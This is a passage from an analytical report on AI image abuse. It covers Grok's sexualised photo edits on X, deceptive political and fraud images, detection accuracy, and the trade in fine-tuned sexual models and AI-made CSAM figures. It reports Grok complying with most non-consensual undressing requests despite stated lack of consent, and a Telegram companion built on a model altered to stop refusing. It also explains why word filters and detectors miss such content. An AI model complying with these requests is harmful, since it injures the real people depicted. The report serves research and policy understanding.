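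Oh's figure is a count and needs no extrapolation, but one hour can't represent a whole week. Her longer analysis, over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. The other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour combined, according to TechSpot. (Indicator gives the 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which is 24 times too low.)

TechSpot reports that 85 per cent of the images in that 24-hour analysis were sexualised. That would mean Oh's program was finding about 7,900 Grok images of all kinds an hour, while the count by Conger and colleagues averages about 20,000. The program probably caught only part of Grok's output, which would make her hourly figures too low, though those two days may have been quiet.

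### Why the social network mattered

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that a person previously had to take to make and spread a fake intimate image: find a suitable tool, obtain a photo of the victim, generate the picture in private and post it somewhere else. On X, a person could do all four with a single public reply.

Users didn't have to install anything because Grok was already part of X. The photo was already there too, often in the victim's own post. The user typed a request underneath, and Grok published the result in the same thread, where the victim's friends, colleagues and followers were likely to see it. An abuser with a private image generator would have to find that audience separately. According to Fortune (2026), some victims told reporters that they had complained to X and heard nothing while the pictures stayed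 up.

Other people probably also learned what was possible from the public requests, since anyone scrolling past could see that a request had worked and copy its wording. Experienced abusers seem to have disliked this openness. Indicator quotes a member of a group that traded tips on Telegram, who complained that people using Grok openly under women's posts would ruin it for everyone and should stick to private groups.

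FLUX.1 was also built into X in 2024, so being part of a social network can't be the whole explanation. FLUX.1 generated pictures from text. It could draw Taylor Swift because many of its training images presumably showed her, but it had no information about what a user's classmate looked like. The 2025 feature could edit a photo of anyone. It was also free at first, and Grok posted the results itself, whereas in 2024 a subscriber made a picture in a chat and then decided whether to share it.

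The two features differed in so many ways, including Musk's promotion of the second, that comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. The comparison also can't measure the effect of open weights, because Grok-2 may have used the closed FLUX.1 [pro], and even if it used an open version, its users didn't need to download the weights.

Grok's millions of images on X are evidence that keeping a model's weights closed doesn't prevent mass abuse if the deployer's safeguards are weak. They don't show that downloadable models do less harm. Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public. Images made at home leave no such record, and nobody knows how many Grok users would otherwise have used another tool.

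### What X changed and what still worked

After the January restrictions, NBC News found on the morning of 9 January that Grok's public account had largely stopped sexualising identifiable people. A paywall alone would not have stopped paying users, so X had probably tightened its filters as well.

AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the group's earlier measurement and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10 per cent by 13 and 14 January. X announced its broader ban only on the 14th, so most of the drop came before the announcement.

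AI Forensics found that the private versions of Grok, on its app and website, would make far more explicit pictures than the public account, including full nudity and sexual acts. A reporter for The Verge then tested Grok with photos of himself and found that it still readily undressed men, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. He didn't have to pay, and the website didn't require an account.

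For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the pictures would be used to degrade them.

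In a second round, at the end of January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests, or 67 per cent. This was down from 82 per cent, but with so few requests the drop could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every one of the same or nearly identical requests. Many of the requests explicitly stated the lack of consent, so Grok's language model had enough information to refuse them. xAI replied to Reuters, "Legacy Media Lies".

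Fontana and colleagues made the best measurement of what came later, using Grok's public conversations from 19 February to 27 March. X had turned down their request for data, so they used ten accounts to sample posts that any visitor could see. They analysed 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 in which the user seemed to have asked for a fake intimate image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of all the conversations analysed.

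In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without those, the share is 2.94 per cent, although the researchers couldn't verify consent in any case. The researchers excluded a further 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, possibly because X had removed them. Even if all of those had been abusive, the share would have stayed below 6 per cent.

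Comparing this 3 per cent with the Center's 65 per cent in January would greatly exaggerate the improvement. The Center counted any realistic person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where the request was explicit and the picture fulfilled it. The two AI Forensics figures make a fairer before-and-after comparison because they come from the same group and use the same category.

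The confirmed cases also suggest what X's filters missed. Many users asked for changes to clothing or pose rather than for nudity, and three quarters of the conversations combined at least two kinds of change. Some users supplied a second image for Grok to copy from, so neither the text nor either picture broke a rule by itself. A filter that looks for forbidden words would miss many of these requests.

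X could have caught much of the abuse more easily by monitoring accounts. Fontana and colleagues traced the 1,526 cases to 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. About 81 per cent of the people depicted appeared to be women. Nearly a quarter seemed to be private individuals, but that figure is unreliable because the model that classified people's roles was right only 52 per cent of the time.

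In April, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised pictures and videos of real women posted on X over the previous month. None of the women were naked or appeared to be minors, and there were far fewer such posts than in January. Most of the posts disappeared after NBC News contacted xAI. X said afterwards that it strictly prohibited such images and that xAI used prompt filters, frequent model updates and continuous monitoring of public use. As X described it, the monitoring doesn't cover the private app and website.

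WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website in June, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). The deepfakes showed celebrities and an American elected official. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were also circulating openly.

By July the company was suing one of its users over alleged CSAM and NCII. Novak (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes* that the company's complaint described Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control". That description is hard to reconcile with the effect of the company's own changes in January, which cut the share of revealing pictures on X by at least four fifths in about two weeks.

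## Deceptive images: what is made and what effect it has

A picture can mislead people without containing anything a filter would normally block. A fake receipt or a fake photo of smoke over a city looks ordinary, and the harm comes from what somebody claims about it. By contrast, many of the sexual images on X were recognisable as abuse from the picture and the request.

### Four kinds of deception

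Political fakes are the easiest to document because reporters look for them. On 9 June 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, posted an image that appeared to show James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, as a woman. According to the fact-checker PolitiFact, Google's Gemini identified most or all of the image as generated or edited with Google AI. Probably few people took it for a real photo. Other political fakes are meant to look real. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes a November 2025 ad in which Mike Collins, a Republican running for the Senate in Georgia, used a deepfake of his Democratic opponent, Jon Ossoff.

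False news pictures show events that never happened. On 22 May 2023, a fake photo of smoke beside the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by accounts with paid verification badges. US share prices dipped briefly, and the local fire department soon said there had been no explosion. Nobody seems to have established which tool made the picture. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites press reports that Google removed its image generator Nano Banana from Google Earth after one day amid concerns about misinformation.

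Forged documents and receipts are usually meant to deceive a single recipient, such as an insurer or an accounts department. In late December 2025, a customer in Austin, Texas, posted an apparently AI-generated photo that a DoorDash driver had submitted as proof of a delivery that never took place. DoorDash removed the driver's account. The tool used to make the photo is unknown. Accountants have begun to prepare for similar fraud with invoices. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* cites guidance from ICAEW, a British accountancy body, on spotting AI-generated invoices.

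The best-known impersonation of private people involved video. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid fraudsters about US$25 million after a video call with fake versions of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. The software used is again unknown. Cases that depend on a still picture are harder to document. The victim of a fake dating profile, for example, sees only the photo and usually can't find out how the fraudster made it.

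Knowing a person may not help viewers spot a fake image of them. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that even people who know a face can't spot the fakes. To imitate a private person, a fraudster has to supply photos of them, either as reference images for an editing model or as training examples for a LoRA adapter.

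### Whether people can tell

In experiments on whether people can tell generated images from real ones, average scores have ranged from slightly below chance to 85 per cent, mostly because the researchers chose very different pictures. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites two studies at the low end. In one, 3,002 people in several countries scored just under 50 per cent on images, and in the other, untrained people scored 48.2 per cent on faces.

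The highest score comes from *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). Each participant judged 20 portraits online, some real and others generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used 120 cases chosen to be difficult, and participants did only slightly better than chance. The scores in two much larger experiments fall between these. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed a week of play in a Microsoft online quiz from August 2024. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Chatzimparmpas and Nakamura, 2025) collected nearly 750,000 judgements, and Kellogg Insight reports its accuracy figures.

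| Experiment | Participants | Generated pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 | 85% |
| Kamali and colleagues | 50,444 | 450 pictures of people and scenes, from models available in 2024 | 76% of fakes, 74% of photographs |
| Roca and colleagues | about 12,500 | about 700 pictures from several generators, including Stable Diffusion | 62% |
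| Pavão | 165 | hard cases from Midjourney | 54% |

The 62 per cent score in the Microsoft quiz is lower than the roughly 68 per cent a player would have scored by calling every picture AI-generated, since about two thirds of them were fakes. Players did best on portraits and worst on landscapes, which may partly explain why Kim and Kim, who used only portraits, got such a high figure. Their participants volunteered through online communities and social media, so they may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

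Older people did worse, especially on phones. In Kim and Kim's data, accuracy on a phone fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age, or 24 points between the ages of 25 and 65. On a computer, it fell by about 9 points between those ages. The 85 per cent average therefore greatly overstates how well pensioners would judge fakes that a fraudster sent to their phones.

Editing part of a real photo may be more dangerous than generating a whole one. Roca and colleagues used an open-weight version of Stable Diffusion to replace one object or area in real photographs, and players got fewer than half of these pictures right. Most of each picture was still genuine, so people had less to notice. But the researchers didn't balance the difficulty of the pictures across techniques, so this result is only suggestive.

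Practice makes people slightly better at telling fakes from real photographs. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised accuracy from 42 to 56 per cent on fakes and from 78 to 82 per cent on real photographs. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that training also helped professionals, but its analysts had unlimited time and could zoom in, conditions very different from scrolling through a feed.

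These experiments all used pictures made before Qwen-Image-2.1 and FLUX 3 Image Klein existed, so they don't show how well people can recognise pictures from today's leading open-weight models. Machines may soon be better than people at this. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the models outperformed young adults, but that the models' confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

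### How detectors fare on unfamiliar models

An automatic detector learns from real and generated pictures. If it learns the quirks of particular generators, it may fail on pictures from a new one, and new open-weight models appear every few weeks.

Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, tested detectors on 14 generators that were not used to train their own detector, FOX. They report AUC, the percentage chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real photo. A perfect detector scores 100 and random guessing scores 50.

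| Detector | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX | OpenAI's GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 30.7 | 68.1 | 29.4 |
| PatchCraft | 32.5 | 67.2 | 59.5 |
| SPAI | 61.2 | 80.0 | 63.7 |
| B-Free | 92.7 | 93.9 | 73.1 |
| RINE, retrained on the data used for FOX | 79.5 | 93.8 | 74.8 |
| FOX | 96.1 | 99.9 | 90.7 |

RINE's score of 30.7 is worse than guessing. It usually rated the real photograph as more likely to be fake than the Stable Diffusion picture, presumably because it relied on flaws that the newer generator no longer produced. Retraining the detector on more recent fakes raised the score to 79.5, so much of the problem was out-of-date training examples.

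For 11 of the 12 detectors in the full comparison, counting retrained versions separately, images from the closed-weight GPT Image 2 were harder to detect than images from the open-weight FLUX models. The comparison is imperfect because the FLUX models tested date from 2024 and the researchers paired the newer generators with a different set of real photographs. The difficulty of detecting an image may depend on how recent the generator is rather than on whether its weights are open.

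Open weights make generated pictures harder to detect. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors get worse when generation settings change, even after training on large datasets. A company that runs a closed model offers users a limited choice of settings, but someone with the weights can change nearly every setting and add adapters, so one downloaded model can produce pictures with many different traces. Researchers are also slow to include new open models in their benchmarks. *GenSyn10* (2026) compared its dataset with existing benchmarks and found that none had pictures from FLUX.2, Qwen-Image-2512 or HunyuanImage 3.0.

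Detectors perform even worse outside the laboratory. In *Fit for Purpose?*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested them on political deepfakes that people had shared on social media since 2018. Academic and government tools did relatively poorly. Paid tools did better, but all the detectors struggled, and simple changes to the files could fool them.

False alarms are a separate problem, and they matter most where fakes are rare. The detector that Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, used on social media posts caught 77.9 per cent of fakes in a test and wrongly flagged only 0.8 per cent of real pictures. On the social network Bluesky it flagged 2.2 per cent of election images. If the test's error rates held there, real pictures would account for this share of the flags:

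0.8 × 0.98 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 36%

The 0.98 is the estimated fraction of Bluesky's images that were real. So even a detector that is right about more than 99 per cent of real photographs could be wrong about more than a third of the images it flags as fake. This result is rough because the 0.8 per cent comes from a test with only 1,057 real images. X had a larger share of fakes, and the same calculation gives an error rate of about one in ten flagged images.

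### How much fakes change

Livernoche and colleagues collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit in the week of the April 2025 Canadian federal election. Their detector flagged 5.9 per cent of the images as AI-generated. About half of those were harmless or unrelated to politics, and some were only logo edits.

On X, the flagged images made up 7.9 per cent of the total but received 0.5 per cent of the views, so a post with a fake averaged roughly one seventeenth of the views of a post with a real picture. Politically harmful fakes got 0.1 per cent of views. Most of the accounts that posted many fakes had few followers, which probably explains much of the difference. Realistic fabricated scenes were less common but drew more views than most of the other political categories.

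View counts don't directly measure whether people believed an image. A picture can reach a million people without persuading any of them, and one that fools a single accountant can cost a company a lot of money. Still, a fake that hardly anyone sees can't change many votes, and there is little evidence from this election that voters saw large numbers of fabricated photographs.

American campaigns have since spent far more on AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item at Nieman Lab, reports that this total was more than 3,000 times the spending in 2024 and that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026), in Fortune, gives an earlier count by a Wesleyan University research group. By 11 October the group had found 220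 campaign videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them didn't disclose it.

That percentage may be too low, and the Wesleyan Media Project itself calls its count an underestimate. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the group followed news reports, looked for AI-made visuals and searched for ads carrying an AI disclaimer. The last method finds only ads that disclose their use of AI, so the ads it missed are probably less honest on average.

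These figures concern ads and video and don't identify open-weight models. They also don't measure deception, because some of the 220 videos used AI to generate a handshake that a campaign would otherwise have taken from stock footage. An ad for Ken Paxton, Talarico's Republican opponent, is at the other end of the range. In it, a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers an invented monologue.

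Heavy spending on AI ads doesn't prove that they work either. Republicans told Axios that the ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, which could be reason enough to use them even if they were no more persuasive. Some campaign operatives warned of a backlash because they thought most voters could now tell what was real. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* also points to growing evidence that such ads may hurt the candidates who run them.

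Sceptics argue more generally that fakes were never scarce. Putting a false caption on an old photo takes seconds and leaves no generated pixels for a detector to find. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes AI as one more tool alongside edited videos and images taken out of context, though faster and easier to get. According to PolitiFact, AI did not play an outsized role in spreading misinformation in the 2024 US election, and bad actors still relied mainly on older tricks. If people mostly accept the fakes that suit what they already think, a larger supply won't change many minds.

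This argument is fairly convincing for elections up to 2025. It is weaker for fraud, where the forger needs a document showing a particular name and amount and can't use an old photo with a new caption instead. It may also become less convincing over time, because the generators of 2024 were worse than later ones and campaigns barely used them.

In Rogelberg's article, Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, raises a different worry, that voters may be tempted to conclude "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything. Fakes could then do harm without fooling anybody, since a politician caught in a genuine photograph could dismiss it as AI-generated.

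In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, participants judged about a quarter of the real photographs to be fake. The three pictures most often misjudged in the Microsoft quiz were also real. One, an archive photo of American troops in Afghanistan that 87 per cent of players got wrong, looked artificial because of its odd light and a helicopter's seemingly frozen rotor blades. But participants in both studies knew that many of the pictures were fake, so they were probably more suspicious than people reading the news.

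The evidence on false denials is better. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by dismissing a true report of a scandal as misinformation. This worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The effect for photographs may fall in between, and people may trust video less now than they did during the experiments.

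### Whether open weights drive deception

The documented cases give little sign that deceptive images come from open-weight models people run themselves. Abbott's picture came from Google, and the tools used to make the Pentagon photo, the delivery photo and the Arup call are unknown. Grok-2's political fakes in 2024 came from some version of FLUX.1, but people made them through xAI's service.

This evidence is biased, however. Gemini could identify Abbott's picture as Google's, probably with the help of a hidden watermark. A picture from a private copy of an open-weight model may carry no mark, so it is more likely to be counted among the cases where the tool is unknown. Counting only the identified cases would therefore make closed models look worse than they are.

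Most deceptive pictures can be made without removing a filter or altering a model, which open weights allow. People who want nude images often need to do one of these, but nudity filters and training without nudity don't affect requests for a fake photo of a flooded street or a restaurant bill. A closed assistant may be the better tool for a forger, because the top closed models still make better pictures than open ones and some can look up what the real document looks like.

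The market for specialised models is consistent with this. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 23,947 models on eight model hubs that their makers advertised for purposes the hubs prohibit or restrict. Only 20 of these, less than 0.1%, were for political misinformation, and another 58 were for spam and deception.

People may use open models for political deception more often than Wang and colleagues' count suggests. They searched for keywords and then classified each model by its advertised purpose. They left out general-purpose models, which are what someone making a false news photo would use. An adapter that makes pictures look like casual phone snapshots would probably count as harmless, though it could be very useful for a hoax. They also counted models rather than the pictures people made with them, and one popular model can produce millions of pictures.

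Open weights probably make the most difference to the impersonation of private people. A hosted service can refuse to work from a stranger's photos or suspend an account that keeps uploading them, but someone with the weights can train an adapter on those photos at home without anyone else knowing. The same count includes 935 models for real-person likenesses and deepfakes, but it is unclear how many serve fraud or hoaxes, because the category also covers likenesses made for fan art and for sexual images.

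## Sexual abuse images and the trade in modified models

Many people who make sexual images with open-weight models use a version that someone else has fine-tuned for the purpose and published on a hub, rather than the developer's original. A business may also offer that version through a website where the user only has to upload a photo. A company with a closed model can refuse to let outsiders retrain it, so this trade depends on open weights far more than making hoaxes or forging receipts does.

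### From the developer to the victim

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain for video that works much the same way for still images. A developer such as Stability AI or Alibaba publishes a model's weights on the hubs, where modifiers download the model, fine-tune it and upload the result, usually as a LoRA adapter. Other people build on the modified version, so one model can pass through a hub many times. Anyone with some technical skill can then make images at home, while others can use a "nudifier", an app or website whose operator runs the model for them, often for money.

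Nudifiers are older than Stable Diffusion. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* describes an app from 2019 that had more than 95,000 active users and couldn't produce images of men, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. The apps have since become easier to use, and their images are more realistic. A user now needs only a yearbook photo or a social media post, and the app produces the picture in minutes.

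At several points in the chain, a few actors serve many users. Kamachee and colleagues cite the research company Graphika, which counted 34 services offering fake intimate images. Their websites had more than 24 million unique visitors in September 2023, an average of about 700,000 each. Many visitors must have left without making anything, and the count doesn't show which models the sites ran. Even so, a payment company that cut off those 34 services would have affected far more people than a hub that deleted 34 adapters.

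### What eight hubs offered

In the September 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, which found few models for political misinformation, makers had advertised 75.74 per cent of the 23,947 models for sexual or nude content.

To build the list, the researchers took 99 keywords from the hubs' own rules and entered them into the hubs' search engines. OpenAI's GPT-5 then read each result's title, tags, description and sample images, first to decide whether it was a text-to-image model and then to judge what its maker was offering. Human reviewers checked 500 results at each step. GPT-5 had missed about a tenth of the image models. When it assigned a prohibited use it was right 88 per cent of the time, and it found 94 per cent of the uses that the reviewers found. As a rough check, these errors nearly cancel out:

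23,947 × 0.88 ÷ 0.94 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 25,000

How the study counts models matters more than GPT-5's mistakes. It counts each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, as a separate entry, so a model with three versions, each on two hubs, appears six times. The hubs themselves label 9,760 entries, or 40.76 per cent, as mirrors of something on another site. The researchers call their total of 23,947 a lower bound because keyword searches miss models with discreet descriptions. That is reasonable for entries, but the number of distinct models could be well below the total.

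An entry counts as "prohibited" if at least one of seven hubs bans or restricts what it offers, even if its own hub allows it. (The eighth site, an archive that collects models from the others, publishes no rules.) The largest category, sexualised poses, has 17,499 entries, but only three of the seven hubs restrict it, and Civitai and Hugging Face aren't among them. Much of the rest is probably drawn pornography, since only about a quarter of all the entries offer realistic sexual content and more than a third involve copyrighted characters. The categories closest to NCII and CSAM are much smaller, with 935 entries for likenesses of real people and 1,105 for minors in sexual contexts, which may include cartoons.

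The study measures a large market in sexual models, only some of which were built for abuse. The others can still harm real people. An adapter that teaches a model to draw nudity has no particular victim at first, but a user can combine it with someone's photo, or with a second adapter of that person's face, to make nude images of them.

The researchers also tested whether the modified models did what their makers advertised. They gave 170 of them, and 18 of the general-purpose models they were built on, two prompts for each type of prohibited content. Another AI model rated the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. The general-purpose models averaged 3.07. The modified ones averaged 3.42 on their own speciality, or 3.49 with the activating words that their makers recommended. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the size of the trade. One reason may be that the averages cover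 every category, including copyrighted characters, which a general-purpose model can draw with little or no modification.

Stable Diffusion and its descendants underlie about 80 per cent of the entries. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, which include some of the best open models of 2026, together account for about 1 per cent. Most of the trade therefore doesn't depend on the latest releases. The low share for newer models doesn't show that their safeguards work, because people have had less time to modify them.

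Some of the modifiers run small businesses. In one group of 668 entries across three hubs, nearly all pointed to the same two documents. One listed prices for 649 characters and art styles that customers could commission as adapters, and the other displayed 914 finished jobs. Customers don't always need their own hardware, since one company offered 3,928 of the study's entries through its hosted service. Because the company runs the models itself, any missing safeguards there are its own choice and not a consequence of downloading.

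### Companions that don't refuse

Programmers also build the models into other software. Wang and colleagues searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and found 1,102 projects that used at least one of the models. Most of the projects they could classify were ordinary tools, such as workflows for ComfyUI, demonstrations and training scripts. They judged that only 15 had a harmful purpose, including five for sexual chat.

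Several of these projects combine an image generator with a language model that does not refuse requests, so that a user can role-play with a character and receive pictures of it. This is a private version of what Grok or ChatGPT does. In the project the researchers examined most closely, an open-weight language model altered to stop it refusing requests wrote the character's messages, and an image model marketed for its sexual content made the pictures. The user could talk to both through the messaging app Telegram. The project's ready-made characters included a girl described as 17.

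The researchers didn't generate pictures with the project, so they show that the components were in place but not that anyone used them to make CSAM. They also don't know how many people use the project. But a hosted assistant could recognize from the conversation that a character is 17 and refuse to request the picture. In this project, the same ability to follow a conversation helps the user get it.

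### Models of one person

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) measured the part of the trade that depicts real people. They used Civitai's own data to list every model that its maker had tagged as showing a celebrity. By the end of December 2024 there were 34,439, four fifths of them LoRA adapters, and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Makers applied the tag loosely, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

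The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 models of real people, 96 per cent of which depicted women. Some makers reported needing only about 20 photos, so people could also make models of private individuals.

It is harder to tell how many of the models were meant for sexual images. About one in seven carried a tag that hinted at sex, and only 0.2 per cent carried one for nudity. But uploaders had a reason to be discreet, because Civitai's rules at the time banned suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so a model with innocent sample pictures could stay up. Hawkins and colleagues made no images with the models, for ethical reasons, and their download figure does not measure how many abusive images people made.

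Only 2,804 accounts uploaded the 34,439 models, and one account uploaded 975 of them. About half of the accounts uploaded one model each, so the other half, roughly 1,400 accounts, supplied 96 per cent of the total.

Civitai's moderation also seems to have kept some material out. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models built for CSAM. The 1,105 entries in the later study come from eight hubs and aren't limited to realistic images, so they don't necessarily contradict this.

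### What Civitai's ban did

Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. In May, under pressure from payment processors and new laws, it banned models made to depict real people. The technology news site 404 Media called the ban a "major blow" to the makers of non-consensual AI pornography.

Users had already begun moving models elsewhere. Nearly four fifths of the April 2025 entries that Wang and colleagues found on the archive site arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai's first change. After the May ban, an organised group saved more than 5,000 models of real people and uploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media, cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without consent, but some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

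A year later, 997 models that had disappeared from Civitai were still available through the archive. That is 11.99 per cent of the archive's 8,318 entries, the figure the researchers give, and about 4 per cent of all 23,947 entries.

A similar migration happened in 2018, after Reddit banned a forum for face-swapped celebrity pornography that had more than 90,000 subscribers. Many of them moved to a dedicated website that combined technical advice with a place to post the results, and it came to describe itself as the largest deepfake community. The ban arguably made things worse for victims, because it moved the most committed abusers to a site where nobody was trying to stop them.

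But the Civitai evidence doesn't show that all the models moved. The 5,000 rescued models equal about one in seven of those that Hawkins and colleagues counted five months earlier. Others surely survive on the archive and on people's own disks, since no hub can recall 14.9 million downloads. Still, Wang and colleagues found only 935 entries for real people across all eight hubs in 2026. The two studies' search methods differ too much to measure a decline by comparing their counts (for example, GPT-5 sometimes missed people whose names the uploader had disguised), but the gap is consistent with a much smaller public supply.

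Kamachee and colleagues argue that a smaller supply reduces harm even if determined people can get round the restrictions. They draw a comparison with piracy, where one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent. Many people who make fake intimate images are teenagers with little skill, so small obstacles might stop a lot of them. The piracy comparison is imperfect because film pirates could get the same film legally, while somebody who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute, though they may lose interest.

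A bigger weakness in the argument is that these teenagers probably don't visit model hubs. They use nudifiers, whose operators need only one working copy of a model and have a strong incentive to find one. Modern editing models also work from an uploaded photo, so they don't need an adapter trained on the victim. A ban on models of real people therefore hinders hobbyists more than businesses. Search engines, app stores and payment processors, which *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* includes in its map of the trade, have more influence over the businesses.

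Hubs could also do more by working together. The archive has no rules, but many of its files are stored on Hugging Face, which does have rules. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 files there to 424 accounts. Four fifths of the collections holding them had a blank description or none, which made them hard to notice on a site that relies heavily on user reports. The researchers suggest that hubs share fingerprints of the files they remove. This would catch exact copies with little effort, but an ordinary fingerprint changes when a model is saved in a slightly different form.

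Civitai's ban probably shrank the open supply of these models and pushed part of it somewhere worse. Nobody knows whether fewer people became victims, because nobody has measured how many images people made before and after the ban.

### What the child abuse figures count

The best-known figures on AI-made CSAM come from two organisations that receive reports, and are easy to misread. In October 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, said it had found more AI-made images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the counts as 6,310 for the half-year and 4,512 for 2025. Both counts cover only still images, not video, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes.

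The IWF's other releases use different units. The combined total in the next table comes from *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), the video figures from *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026) and the number of reports from *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The two figures of "about 7,000" are calculated from the 14 per cent rise the charity gives for the combined total.

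| Unit | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |
| Videos | 13 | 3,440 | – |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,512 | 6,310 |
| Reports containing realistic AI material | 193 | 491 | – |

Between 2024 and 2025, reports rose by 154 per cent and the combined total by 14 per cent, while still images seem to have fallen by more than a third. (The 2025 images and videos don't quite add up to 8,029, so the releases may use slightly different criteria.) The fall makes the 2026 figure look a little less dramatic, since it is 2.8 times the monthly rate of 2025 but only about 1.8 times that of 2024.

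These numbers all depend on where the charity's analysts look and what they recognise. A single forum can add thousands of images to one year's total. AI-generated images are also getting harder to recognise. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that analysts used to notice an overly polished look, but that this stopped being a dependable sign in 2025. Some generated images may now pass as photographs and not be counted.

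The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. Kamachee and colleagues note that these reports also cover other kinds of exploitation, including AI-written guides to grooming children and the use of nudifiers, so the totals don't measure the number of generated images. A report may also contain one file or many, and the total can jump when a large company starts searching more thoroughly.

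The figure may also undercount the AI-made images that companies report. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) explain in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that companies don't always mark an image as AI-made when they report it, sometimes because they fear mislabelling a photo of a child who is in danger. Neither organisation's totals measure how common the abuse is or separate open-weight models from closed ones. Both also leave out people who make images on a private computer and never share them.

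### What it does to people

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* cites research that found psychological, financial and reputational harm to adult victims, who also tend to withdraw from the internet for fear of more harassment. That can push women out of public life. In 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a campaign group, found tens of thousands of fake intimate images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women.

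Children can become victims without ever taking an intimate picture. Ó Ciardha and colleagues describe offenders using innocent photos from social media and even pictures of children in public places. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves to a service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these fakes may have been made with ordinary editing software. The charity and the British police have advised parents to limit who can see their children's photos. This may help against strangers but does little to stop classmates, who can take photos themselves.

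Some children use AI to make explicit images of their classmates. In one survey that Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite, one in ten minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This figure doesn't measure how many children are victims or offenders, since a whole school can know about a single picture. The motives young people gave in another survey included curiosity, arousal, peer pressure and revenge.

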